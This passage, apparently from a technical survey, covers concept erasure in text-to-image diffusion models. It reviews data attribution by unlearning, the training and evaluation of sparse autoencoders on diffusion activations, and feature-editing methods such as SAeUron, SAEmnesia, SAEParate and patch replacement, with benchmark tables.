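Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, turned the problem around. Making the model forget each training image in turn, to see whether it can still produce the picture, would take far too long. They made the model forget the generated picture, once, and then measured which training images it had become worse at reconstructing. The score of a training image z is the rise in its loss:

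score(z) = loss(z, after unlearning) − loss(z, before unlearning)

If unlearning a generated picture of a bus makes the model much worse at reconstructing one training photograph of a bus seen from the same angle, that photograph was probably important for generating the picture.

Unlearning a generated picture by simply raising the loss on it damages the whole model and makes the scores meaningless. The researchers therefore used Fisher information, an estimate of how much the rest of the training data depends on each weight, to scale that weight's change. Without this scaling, the method identified influential images no better than chance. It worked best when they changed only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, which many erasure methods also edit.

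### Retraining without the top-ranked images

Training images can look similar to a generated picture without having influenced it. The real test of an attribution method is to delete its top-ranked images, train a new model from scratch and see whether that model can still produce the picture. Wang and colleagues did this with a model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from MSCOCO. For each of 110 generated pictures and each attribution method, they removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 images and retrained. They then measured how much the loss on the picture had risen, and generated again from the same prompt and starting noise to compare the result with the original.

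*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, repeated the comparison a year later with newer methods and also compared computational requirements. In the table, a larger rise in loss means the method found more influential images. The last column measures how similar the new picture is to the old one, so lower is better.

| Method | Time per picture | Storage | Loss rise, 500 removed (×10⁻³) | Loss rise, 4,000 removed (×10⁻³) | CLIP similarity, 4,000 removed |
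|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 | 0.785 |
| DINO image similarity | 11.6 ms | 354 MB | 4.76 | 8.06 | 0.627 |
| TRAK | 3.76 min | 290 GB | 5.18 | 7.05 | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 | 0.644 |
| Unlearning (2024) | 2.28 h | 438 MB | 5.57 | 9.78 | 0.636 |
| Unlearning (2025 version) | 2.28 h | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 | 0.580 |
| Fast version | 18.7 ms | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 | 0.605 |

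The first row is the baseline for the others. Removing random images raised the loss by about 3.5 whether the researchers took out 500 or 4,000, so retraining alone accounts for that much. With 4,000 images removed, the 2025 unlearning method added 7.23 above this baseline. DINO, a general-purpose network for comparing images that doesn't use the diffusion model, added 4.59. Searching for similar pictures therefore achieved more than 60% of the unlearning method's effect with almost no computation, and it beat TRAK. The ranking also depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the pictures pixel by pixel, D-TRAK's deletions caused the largest changes.

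The unlearning method is accurate but slow because it has to check every training image for every query. At the same rate, searching 400 million images would take about 320 days on one GPU. To make searches faster, Wang and colleagues ran the method on 5,000 generated pictures and trained a small network to predict its rankings from image and text features. A new query then needs only a similarity search, which takes far less time than the 21.5 seconds needed to generate the picture. However, the network predicts only the order of the training images, so its rankings don't show whether the top image mattered far more than thousands of others or only slightly more.

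They also applied the fast version to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with training images from LAION. Retraining Stable Diffusion for each query was not feasible, so they checked only whether the fast version agreed with the slow one, among 100,000 candidates per picture that a similarity search had already selected. The decisive test, retraining without the identified images, is still missing for the kind of model that people most want to erase concepts from. Other retraining tests have also used small models. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses no gradients, removed the top 1,000 images for each of 60 pictures, but its tests used CIFAR-2 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

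### From pictures to concepts

All these methods explain a whole picture, but erasure targets one concept in it. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, the top-ranked images may be other pencil drawings, which don't help the character's owner. Park and colleagues changed the formula so that g describes only the concept. They use the difference between the model's noise predictions for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing", much as classifier-free guidance does.

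One test of Concept-TRAK used a small model that had seen blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, but never a red triangle. The model could still draw one by combining what it had learned. D-TRAK's top ten images for the concept "red" included no red shapes, because it ranked images only by whether they contained triangles. Concept-TRAK got 90% right for colour and 80% for shape. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reached about 93% on average in a similar test by comparing how the model's activations respond to a concept over the course of denoising. These scores count whether the top images contain the right colour or shape. That is a weaker standard than retraining, since an image can contain red without having affected what the model learned about red.

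For erasure, it is often most useful to measure the influence of a whole group of training images, such as everything by one painter. Adding up scores for single images doesn't measure this, because their effects overlap. Deleting one of a thousand paintings in the same style changes little, even though deleting all of them might remove the style. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses unlearning to approximate, for each group, a model trained without it, then measures how much worse that model accounts for the image being traced. On CIFAR-10, this was about 100 times faster than retraining without each group, and it identified the most important group more reliably than image similarity did. For Stable Diffusion, the retrained models used for comparison all started from the same pretrained weights, so they can't show how a model trained entirely without the style would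 behave.

### Using attribution in an erasure

The easiest useful step is to repeat the neutral-prompt experiment with the model and concept in question. It needs no training, and it shows which layers are worth editing. Published layer numbers are a reasonable starting point for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its fine-tuned versions, but not for a model like DeepFloyd, where the location changes with the prompt. Running the same experiment on neighbour concepts shows whether they depend on the same layers, and so how much damage to expect from editing those layers. The experiment can't rule out other ways the model could produce the concept, since it only changes the text input to each layer.

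Attribution to training images is useful when someone is going to retrain a model, and it can reveal sources that a caption search would miss, such as the holiday photographs from which CommonCanvas apparently learned to draw Mickey Mouse. It can't erase anything from a finished model, because deleting an image from the dataset doesn't change the weights. It also requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. Retraining results need careful reading in a dispute, because deleting 4,000 images can stop a model from reproducing one particular picture of a bus while it still learns to draw buses from thousands of other photographs.

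## Training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model

Attribution can narrow a concept down to a few layers, but those layers also generate related concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers edit individual features instead of whole layers. To train one, they choose a block, a set of images, the denoising steps and the dictionary size, and these choices affect which concepts the SAE can separate.

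### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder takes an activation x, which in the U-Net blocks discussed here is a list of 1,280 numbers, and computes a strength for every feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here z is the list of strengths, the columns of the matrix D are the decoder directions, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. For SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja used 20,480 features with k = 32, so each reconstructed activation is the offset plus a weighted sum of 32 decoder directions.

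The dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions because a network can store many concepts as overlapping directions, as long as only a few are present at once. This is called superposition, and it explains why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and why researchers look for directions instead.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a smaller auxiliary term:

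loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · auxiliary loss

The auxiliary term is meant to revive dead features, which never reach the top k and so never activate. These features have no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't improve them. The auxiliary term measures the error of a second reconstruction that uses only dead features, which lets training update them. Cywiński and Deja set α to 1/32 and counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for 10 million training vectors. Their SAE for objects still had dead features at the end of training, while their SAE for styles had none.

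Plain TopK uses as many features for a patch of blank sky as for a face. BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest feature strengths across a batch of B activations, so detailed patches can use more than k features and empty ones fewer. Cywiński and Deja used BatchTopK in training, and their SAEs generally gave the centre of the image more features than the background.

Two older alternatives don't fix the number of active features. An L1 SAE adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets any strength below it to zero, and adds a penalty for each feature that stays active. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both with TopK in *D-Scope*. They tuned the penalties to get 64 to 100 active features per activation, but the finished SAEs had 51 to 226. Two SAEs of different types may therefore differ in sparsity as well, which makes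 them harder to compare.

### Choosing a block

The usual way to choose a block is to skip each one in turn and see how the image changes. Surkov and colleagues did this for the 11 cross-attention blocks of SDXL Turbo. Skipping down.2.1 changed the whole composition, including the size and orientation of objects. Skipping up.0.1 removed most colour and texture. Skipping mid.0 or up.0.0 had subtler effects. They trained one SAE on each of these four blocks.

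Cywiński and Deja chose two blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the same way, up.1.1 for objects and up.1.2 for styles. Skipping up.1.2 removed the style almost completely, but objects were only degraded and still visible when up.1.1 was skipped. Other parts of the model must therefore also help to draw objects, so an SAE trained on up.1.1 can't capture everything the model uses to draw them.

The choice of activation to train the SAE on also matters. Surkov and colleagues used a block's update (its output minus its input), which isolates that block's contribution. Xu and colleagues used the full output, which also includes what earlier blocks added.

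### Collecting activations

SAeUron's training set shows how quickly the data grow. Cywiński and Deja took 80 prompts for each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects, which makes 1,600, and added a version of each prompt in each of 50 styles, for a total of 81,600. Each image takes 50 denoising steps, and at each step the block produces a 16×16 grid of activations:

81,600 × 50 × 16 × 16 = 1,044,480,000

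That is about 1.04 billion vectors of 1,280 numbers per block if all are kept, or about 2.7 terabytes at two bytes per number. This counts only the denoiser's prompted run. The researchers discarded activations from the unprompted run, although the finished SAE processes both during generation. Training took 28 hours for the object block and 59 hours for the style block on one workstation GPU.

A billion vectors collected this way are less varied than one might expect, because neighbouring steps are very similar and the same 1,600 scenes recur in every style. Surkov and colleagues collected 384 million vectors per block from one-step images, but these came from 1.5 million different captions.

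The training images should include the concept to be erased. Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles. With it, they could suppress those 25 styles in 99.76% of images, but the other 25 in only 51%. SAeUron's main results come from the easier case, where the training images included every target.

### Choosing denoising steps

The simplest approach is to train an SAE on a one-step model and reuse it on models that take more steps. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs only on one-step SDXL Turbo images, but these still explained most of the variance in activations at every step of four-step Turbo and the original SDXL. Adding a "tiger texture" feature also worked in SDXL. Reusing SAEs saves a lot of computation, although good reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature keeps its meaning across steps and models.

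SAeUron pools activations from all 50 steps and trains one SAE on them. That SAE still worked when generation took 100 steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) instead trains a separate SAE for each step it studies. Separate SAEs can adapt to each noise level, but feature 12 at one step has no connection to feature 12 at the next, so researchers have to match features across steps afterwards.

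Yeung and colleagues modelled time explicitly, building on their finding that a linear model can largely predict each sampled activation from the one before. They sampled activations at six points during denoising. They kept the first in full and, for each of the other five, kept only the residual, which is the part the linear model failed to predict. They then trained one SAE on all six pieces together, so each feature describes how activations change during denoising.

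The residuals help because anything that appears in an image usually stays there. If a horse's outline forms at the third point, it remains in the raw activations at the fourth, fifth and sixth, but shows up in the residuals mainly at the third. In the residualized SAE, 64% of features had at least three-fifths of their weight on a single transition between points, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the raw sequence.

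To test whether features contain information about when something changed, the researchers switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They did this at four known points for 290 pairs of prompts, then trained a classifier to predict when the switch happened from the change in the features. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| SAE design | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy, five features | Variance explained, raw activations | Variance explained, residuals |
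|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residualized sequence | 45% | 40% | 47% | 31% |
| Raw sequence | 31% | 33% | 58% | 18% |
| Separate SAEs, on residuals | 63% | 42% | 44% | 33% |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | 53% | 20% |

Separate SAEs had the highest accuracy with all features, partly because each feature belongs to one step, so the list of active features identifies the step. The residualized SAE nearly matched them with five features, and its features could also be followed through the whole process. However, it reconstructed the raw activations less accurately than the SAE trained on them, and it steered images only about as well as the other designs. For erasure, it may be most useful for showing when an edit has to begin.

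Other studies also suggest that composition settles before detail. Tinaz and colleagues examined how the effects of edits to composition and style vary during denoising. Surkov and colleagues found that edits in SDXL preserved more of the original image when they started later, and that features from the style block took effect later than those from the composition block. Cywiński and Deja found that features became more useful for identifying styles from about the 30th of 100 steps, later than for objects. Edits to a painting style may therefore be able to start later than edits to an object.

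### Setting width and sparsity

There is no standard size for an SAE. These are the main settings in the four studies:

| Study | Model | Numbers per input | Features | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | 1,280 | 5,120 | 160 |
| Cywiński and Deja | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1,280 | 20,480 | 32 |
| Yeung and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7,680 (six points) | 3,840 | 50 on average |
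| Xu and colleagues | SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt | 1,152 | 18,432 | 64 with TopK |

Surkov and colleagues tried several values of k and several widths. Explained variance rose every time they increased k, and it tended to rise with width too. Choosing an SAE by explained variance alone would therefore favour the largest and least sparse one, even though sparsity is supposed to keep concepts apart.

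### Checking the dictionary

Xu and colleagues showed how misleading good reconstruction can be. They trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. The 150 cover every combination of model, five layers, three SAE types and five ways of preparing the input. Besides explained variance, they measured two things:

- **Utilisation** is the share of features that had activated at least once in the last 256,000 training vectors.
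- **Coverage** is the share of 184 sampled features that activated in at least 64 of 1,000 test images, which gives a person enough examples to judge what the feature responds to.

Here are some of the results for Nitro-1-PixArt. "Centred" means that the offset b started at the average activation instead of at zero.

| Layer and SAE | Explained variance | Utilisation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
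| Layer 2, TopK | 99.97% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Layer 14, TopK | 97.21% | 65.5% | 39.7% |
| Layer 14, TopK, centred | 97.31% | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| Layer 14, JumpReLU, centred | 96.77% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| Layer 26, TopK, centred | 94.50% | 100% | 99.5% |

The first SAE reconstructed its layer almost perfectly using fewer than 300 of its 18,432 features. A concept without its own feature would be hard to find in that SAE, and harder still to edit. At layer 14, centring barely changed the TopK SAE's explained variance but brought thousands more features into use. Centring raised utilisation in every matched comparison and is very easy to try.

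High coverage isn't always necessary. A feature for something rare, such as bird feeders, could fail the 64-image test and still be the feature needed to erase that concept. Xu and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so small differences between SAEs may be due to chance.

### Naming features

An SAE's features are identified only by number, so Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can describe images, caption the features of the down.2.1 block. They gave it, for each feature, some images in which the feature was inactive, a series in which it became steadily more active, and the images that activated it most. Masked copies showed which regions activated the feature. Some captions were specific, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". Others, such as "Concept of containment or organized enclosure", were too vague to be much help in choosing what to erase.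 GPT-4o's captions for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects, were unsatisfactory.

The captions describe what activates a feature better than they predict when it will activate. The researchers generated images from the 100 prompts most similar to each caption. On average, 60% of the images made for a feature activated it somewhere in the image, compared with 6% for a random baseline. Some of the misses may come from bad captions or from images that didn't follow the prompt. Still, someone who turns off the "eyewear" feature should expect some glasses to depend on other features. Anyone can try more than 20,000 features in *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, an online demo by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues.

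D-Scope finds features without captions. For each feature, Xu and colleagues collected the 64 image patches that activated it most, one per image. SigLIP 2, a network that maps images and text into the same vector space, turned each patch into a vector, and a weighted average of these vectors represented the feature. When a user types "red dress", the program returns the feature whose average is closest to the vector for that text.

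Searching with the vector for "red dress" often finds a feature for dresses instead of redness. D-Scope can therefore subtract the vector for "dress" before searching, which Xu and colleagues call contrastive retrieval. The user can look at the 64 patches before using the feature.

### Evidence that features correspond to concepts

Cywiński and Deja tested whether features could identify the object in an image. For each object, they selected the features (1.9 on average) that were unusually active when the prompt named it. They then classified each image by its five nearest neighbours, using feature strengths from the unprompted run, where no text could directly reveal the object. Classification with the selected features was highly accurate at most denoising steps. But the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than chance, so information about the object is not confined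 to the selected features. Turning off the selected features may therefore leave enough information in the rest of the model to generate the object.

A single feature can also work as a detector. Xu and colleagues used images that people had labelled for nudity to choose one SANA-Sprint feature, then tested it on 118 new images. Its AUROC was 0.980, meaning a randomly chosen image with nudity scored higher than one without it 98% of the time. All the images came from the same unedited model under controlled prompts, so this result doesn't show how the feature would perform after an erasure or on an attacker's prompts.

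Neither test changes the image. Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to find out what happens when someone adds and removes features during generation. It works as follows:

1. Generate two images from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same prompt with "pig".
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the bunny and the pig.
3. Find the features that differ most in strength between the two marked regions.
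4. Generate the bunny again, subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's.
5. Measure how well the result matches the pig prompt, and how much it differs from the original picture.

The benchmark has 296 such pairs in nine categories, including changes of colour, pose and background. In eight of the nine, editing SAE features produced pictures that matched the new prompt better than editing neurons or whole activations, for the same amount of change to the picture. Editing whole activations, which requires no SAE, was still highly effective.

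The exception was deleting an object, the category closest to concept erasure. The object often moved to another part of the picture, possibly because the edit applied only to the region where it had been. Erasing a concept requires suppressing it wherever it might appear.

RIEBench also showed that the blocks specialise. Features from up.0.1 were selected most often for changes of colour, material, background and style, and features from up.0.0 for the other categories. Features from down.2.1 were rarely selected, even though adding them by hand had strong effects on the image. The selection ranks features by how active they are, so it can overlook features that would change the image a lot.

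SAEs can also help find concepts that a model rarely draws. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the outputs of DINOv2, a separate network for analysing images. They compared how strongly each feature responded to real photographs and to images generated from the same captions by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. The models produced some things too rarely, including bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and others too often, including wood textures and palm trees. The SAE was not trained on the image models' internal activations, so these results don't show whether the models' own features have clear meanings.

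### How much one feature can do

Xu and colleagues then measured how well a single feature can steer an image. Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, such as turning a green dress red or a wooden chair into a metal one. At every denoising step, they changed the activation h at each position p in the object's region:

h′ₚ = hₚ + ρ · R · u

The vector u is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. R is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, and ρ sets the strength of the edit.

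They compared the feature with what they call a dense direction. To compute it, they generated a second image from a prompt for the desired result, such as a red dress. They averaged the activations over the dress in each image, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the difference to length 1. This direction uses information that D-Scope doesn't have, because it requires generating the target image first.

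Everything else stayed the same: the original prompt, starting noise, region, layer, formula and the ten strengths they tried. For each case and method, they kept the strength with the best score, which is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited region and the target text. The table shows scores multiplied by 1,000, using features from contrastive retrieval.

| Model | Dense direction | Best SAE | Best SAE's share | Average share, 15 SAEs |
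|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 69% |
| SANA (many steps) | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 82% |

The SAEs in the last row are reused from SANA-Sprint, so this is another case of one-step features working in a model with more steps. Contrastive retrieval beat the direct search in all 45 comparisons. The three SAEs with the fewest searchable features steered worst, but among the other 12 on Nitro, those with more features tended to do slightly worse.

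The 86% is a share of the score, not of successful edits, and it may overstate how well the features work. SigLIP 2 was used to choose the feature, pick the best strength and score the result, so its errors could favour the method at every stage. The benchmark also has no random direction for comparison, and taking the best of ten strengths would give even a useless direction some apparent gain. On both SANA models, the best SAE also changed more of the picture outside the region than the dense direction did.

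Most of these cases give an object a new attribute, which is easier to confirm than the absence of a concept. When Xu and colleagues used single features to suppress ten styles, a classifier stopped recognising the target style in 53.8% of images from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro.

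## Removing a concept by editing sparse features

Xu and colleagues suppressed a style in about half of their images by steering one feature at a time. Cywiński and Deja reached almost 97% with SAeUron, which also edits a single feature per denoising step when the target is a style. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because SAeUron's comes from a model fine-tuned on the artificial styles of UnlearnCanvas. Most later work on erasure with SAEs is an attempt to improve SAeUron.

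### How SAeUron erases a concept

The first job is to choose the features. Cywiński and Deja generate images from prompts that contain the target concept and from prompts that don't, pass the activations through the SAE, and give every feature i a score at every denoising step:

score(i) = μᵢ(with) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with) − μᵢ(without) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without)

Here μᵢ is the average strength of feature i at that step, computed separately for images with the concept and images without it. Dividing by the total for all features turns this average into a share of the SAE's activity, so a feature that is strong in every image does not score higher just for being strong. If a feature accounts for 1.8% of the activity in images of horses and 0.2% in other images, its score is 0.016.

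The researchers then edited only the features that scored above a threshold. For styles, they set the threshold at the 99.999th percentile of the scores, which selects one of the 20,480 features at each step. For objects, they tuned the percentile separately for each target and usually edited one to three features.

During generation, the SAE sits between the chosen block and the next one. At every image position it computes the feature strengths z and changes those of the selected features:

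zᵢ′ = γ · μᵢ(with) · zᵢ  if zᵢ > μᵢ(all)

The multiplier γ is negative, and μᵢ(all) is the feature's average strength over all validation images. Strengths below that average stay unchanged, which protects positions where the feature is only faintly active, such as the field around a horse.

The last step is to decode the result back into the network. The SAE for objects fails to reproduce about 18% of the variance in its block, so passing on its output alone would degrade every image. Cywiński and Deja therefore add the reconstruction error back. The next block receives the original activation plus the change in the selected features:

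x′ = x + Σᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) · dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i. Suppose a horse feature has a strength of 2 at some position, its average on horse images is 0.5, and γ is −20. The new strength is −20 × 0.5 × 2 = −20, so the activation moves by −22 along the feature's direction. Setting the feature to zero would move it by −2, which would probably not be enough to remove the horse. However, an edit eleven times as large has side effects.

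Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of −1 for every style. For objects, they also tuned the multiplier, choosing values from −1 for towers to −30 for cats.

### Results and costs

SAeUron averaged 97.85 for styles on UnlearnCanvas, the highest average in the comparison, followed by ESD at 91.17. For objects it averaged 83.69, well behind SalUn's 94.28. Its weakest score for objects was cross-domain retention, with the classifier recognising the requested style in only 76.78% of images after SAeUron erased an object.

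Other figures for SAeUron on objects appear in two later papers, *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) and *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

| SAeUron's scores according to | Target | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and Deja | Styles | 96.76 | 98.70 | 98.10 | 97.85 |
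| Cywiński and Deja | Objects | 84.23 | 90.05 | 76.78 | 83.69 |
| Cassano and colleagues (SAEmnesia) | Objects | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| Kim and colleagues | Objects | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |

Different multipliers may explain part of the spread. For bears, Cywiński and Deja list −5 and the SAEmnesia paper lists −30. The multipliers for all 20 objects average about −12 in the original paper and −21 in the later one. Any claimed improvement over SAeUron therefore depends on which SAeUron figures are the baseline. SAEmnesia's average of 91.51 is 9 points better than one set and less than 2 points better than another.

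Once the SAE exists, using it requires little computation. It takes 0.2 GB of storage, and the same SAE can erase any number of concepts. Cywiński and Deja put the slowdown during generation at 10%, but Cassano and colleagues measured 2.6% and Kim and colleagues about 2%. Tuning takes longer. According to the SAEmnesia paper, trying seven multipliers with each of 30 possible sets of features requires 210 evaluations per object. Because the SAE is an add-on, it suits an online service but not a public release.

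### Tying each concept to one feature

An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations often spreads a concept over several features, which researchers call feature splitting. The SAEmnesia method tries to prevent this with labels, which it gets for free from the prompts that produced the training images. Cassano and colleagues start from an ordinary trained SAE, use SAeUron's score to find the best feature for each concept, and then continue training with a longer loss:

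loss = SAE loss + 3 · (assignment + 0.1 · decorrelation) + 0.01 · sparsity

The assignment term is −log σ(v), where v is the strength of the assigned feature before TopK and σ maps v to a number between 0 and 1. The term shrinks as the "horse" feature responds more strongly to activations from horse prompts. The decorrelation term penalises object features whose strengths rise and fall with those of style features, and the sparsity term keeps all strengths small. The balance between the weights matters, because when the researchers raised one weight from 3 to 10, the model produced completely white images.

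After this training, the top score for flowers rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and the average multiplier for objects shrank to −6.6. Only the multiplier needs tuning, so tuning takes seven evaluations instead of 210. Unlearning accuracy on objects was 94.65%, with 91.39% in-domain and 88.48% cross-domain retention.

However, the decorrelation term doesn't separate one object from another. Dogs and cats shared their most active feature at ten denoising steps in both SAeUron and the main version of SAEmnesia. Giving each concept its own feature also becomes harder as the number of concepts grows. The researchers tested 70 and expect trouble with tens of thousands.

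Guided SAEs (G-SAEs), which Ruben Härle and colleagues designed for language models, also tie labelled concepts to chosen features. Cassano and colleagues adapted them to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Look But Don't Touch*. Wherever a feature is active, this version moves the activation a fixed distance against the feature's decoder direction instead of multiplying the feature's strength. It suppressed 78.14% of objects, fewer than SAeUron, but kept about 96% of everything else.

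### Separating concepts that overlap

Kim and colleagues take another route with SAEParate. A concept may use several features, but different concepts should produce clearly different patterns of activity. For each training image they average the feature strengths over all positions, giving more weight to positions where cross-attention to the concept's word is high. They scale the resulting list to length 1 and call it u. For two images i and j of the same concept, the added loss is:

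−log [ exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · uₖ / τ) ]

The sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is fixed at 0.07. The loss is small when two horse pictures have similar patterns and pictures of anything else have different ones. This is contrastive learning, a standard way to train image and text encoders. SAEParate also gives the encoder an extra layer with a nonlinear step, because a single layer has trouble separating overlapping concepts.

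Both changes are necessary. In a test with an eighth of the training data, the ordinary SAE suppressed 58.14% of objects. The contrastive loss alone raised this to 83.82%, the extra layer alone lowered it to 47.55%, and the two together reached 95.59%. With the full data, SAEParate averaged 95.12 on objects, slightly above SalUn, and 99.05 on styles. But training the object SAE took 46 hours on a much faster GPU, and reconstruction was somewhat worse.

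SAEParate's advantage over SAeUron is largest for narrow targets. When the target is a combination such as dogs in a cartoon style, SAeUron suppressed it in 63% of images but kept only 16.98% of other objects in the same style. SAEParate suppressed 94.11% and kept 93.49%. Kim and colleagues also tried to erase golden retrievers while keeping 13 other dog breeds. SAEParate suppressed the target every time and kept 77.2% of the other breeds, compared with 33.1% for SAeUron.

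Erasing several objects at once shows the same difference. Kim and colleagues added targets one by one. After five, SAeUron suppressed nearly all of them, but its average retention had fallen from 97.91% to 4.96%, meaning the model could draw hardly anything the classifiers recognised. SAEParate retained 87.67% but suppressed some of the five objects in only two-thirds of images. In the SAEmnesia paper's similar test with nine objects, SAeUron's retention fell to 48.4% and SAEmnesia's to 60.9%. The two tests used different objects and settings, but neither supports combining many object edits without testing them together.

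### Editing the text embedding instead

An SAE can also work on the output of the text encoder, before the prompt reaches the denoiser. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) takes the embedding x_C of a phrase such as "nudity", encodes it with an SAE, and adds the decoded result to the embedding of the user's prompt:

x_steered = x + D(λ · E(x_C))

E is the encoder, D is the decoder's matrix, and λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. The researchers used this method to reduce nudity and violence. It doesn't require choosing features by hand or training an SAE on every denoising step, and the same SAE works for any image model with the same text encoder.

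El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, drop the encoder. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, they gave each concept in a short list, such as "blond hair" or "gun", its own block of ten numbers. They learned these numbers together with a decoder that uses them to reproduce the embeddings of about 1,500 prompts. Training took 12 minutes on one GPU. Setting a block to zero removes the concept, and swapping blocks replaces it. Changing hair colour worked in every image they inspected, more than 50 in total, but the rest of the picture sometimes changed too. They report no erasure rates on a benchmark.

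Both methods rely on the concept entering through the text. Cassano and colleagues note in the SAEmnesia paper that edits to the text encoder alone can fail against attacks that exploit deeper parts of the model. A denoiser can also draw an object that the prompt doesn't name, so a text edit alone is a weak choice if the erasure should hold when the prompt only hints at the concept.

### What steering does to the picture

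In *Look But Don't Touch*, Cassano and colleagues tried to measure the damage that steering does to images. They generated one image for each object, with and without the edit, and recorded the activations wherever the SAE detected the object. With a medium-strength multiplier, 27.6% of the values in SAeUron's edited activations fell outside the normal distribution, compared with 28% for SAEmnesia, 18.8% for G-SAE and 83.7% for an SAE on SDXL Turbo.

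The lengths of the activation vectors changed even more. Normal lengths cluster around 100, but some edited vectors reached 1,000. For SAeUron, 51.3% of the edited vectors had lengths outside the distribution of normal lengths. The denoiser's later layers were not trained on such inputs, so their output is unpredictable.

To measure how often editing damaged the images, the researchers used Qwen2-VL, a model that can answer questions about pictures. They had it label an image as bad if it contained a large blob that clashed with the surrounding style, consisted mostly of one flat colour, or showed only a faint outline. It found such artifacts in 2% of images from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 model, compared with 57% for SAeUron, 49.8% for SAEmnesia and 43.1% for G-SAE.

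Labels help to concentrate a concept in one feature, but editing that feature can still damage the image. A feature can detect horses well, yet multiplying its decoder direction by a large negative number can replace the horse with an artifact instead of the field behind it. SAEParate uses multipliers as small as −0.1 for many objects, which might reduce the problem, but this is a guess because Kim and colleagues report good FID scores and no artifact rate.

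### Replacing patches instead of steering

The alternative in *Look But Don't Touch* is to use the SAE only as a detector. At each denoising step, the method works as follows:

1. Mark every position where a feature selected for the concept is stronger than its average.
2. Mark the positions next to these as well, because traces of an object spread to its neighbours.
3. Replace the activation at each marked position with one from a randomly chosen unmarked position in the same image.

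If a horse stands in a field, the horse's positions receive activations from the grass and the sky. Every activation comes from the model's own computation, so none is far outside the normal range, and there is no multiplier to tune. Taking activations from random positions worked better than taking them from the nearest unmarked ones.

Without marking neighbours, the method suppressed only 49.12% of objects when it used SAeUron's SAE. Marking one ring of neighbours raised this to 85.37%, and marking a second raised it to 88.82%. With the SAEmnesia SAE, however, the second ring reduced retention too much, so Cassano and colleagues recommend marking one.

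The table shows the results for objects in percent.

| SAE and edit | Unlearning accuracy | In-domain retention | Cross-domain retention | Artifact rate | Global Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, steering | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 | 72.47 |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 | 84.19 |
| SAEmnesia, steering | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 | 81.18 |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 | 91.44 |
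| G-SAE, steering | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 43.1 | 81.69 |
| G-SAE, replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 22.5 | 90.88 |

Replacement cut SAeUron's artifacts from 57% to 16.3%. It suppressed slightly fewer objects and preserved fewer of the other objects, but it preserved styles much better. With G-SAE, replacement suppressed far more objects than steering did.

The Global Average adds image quality to the usual three scores:

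Global Average = (unlearning accuracy + in-domain retention + cross-domain retention + (100 − artifact rate)) / 4

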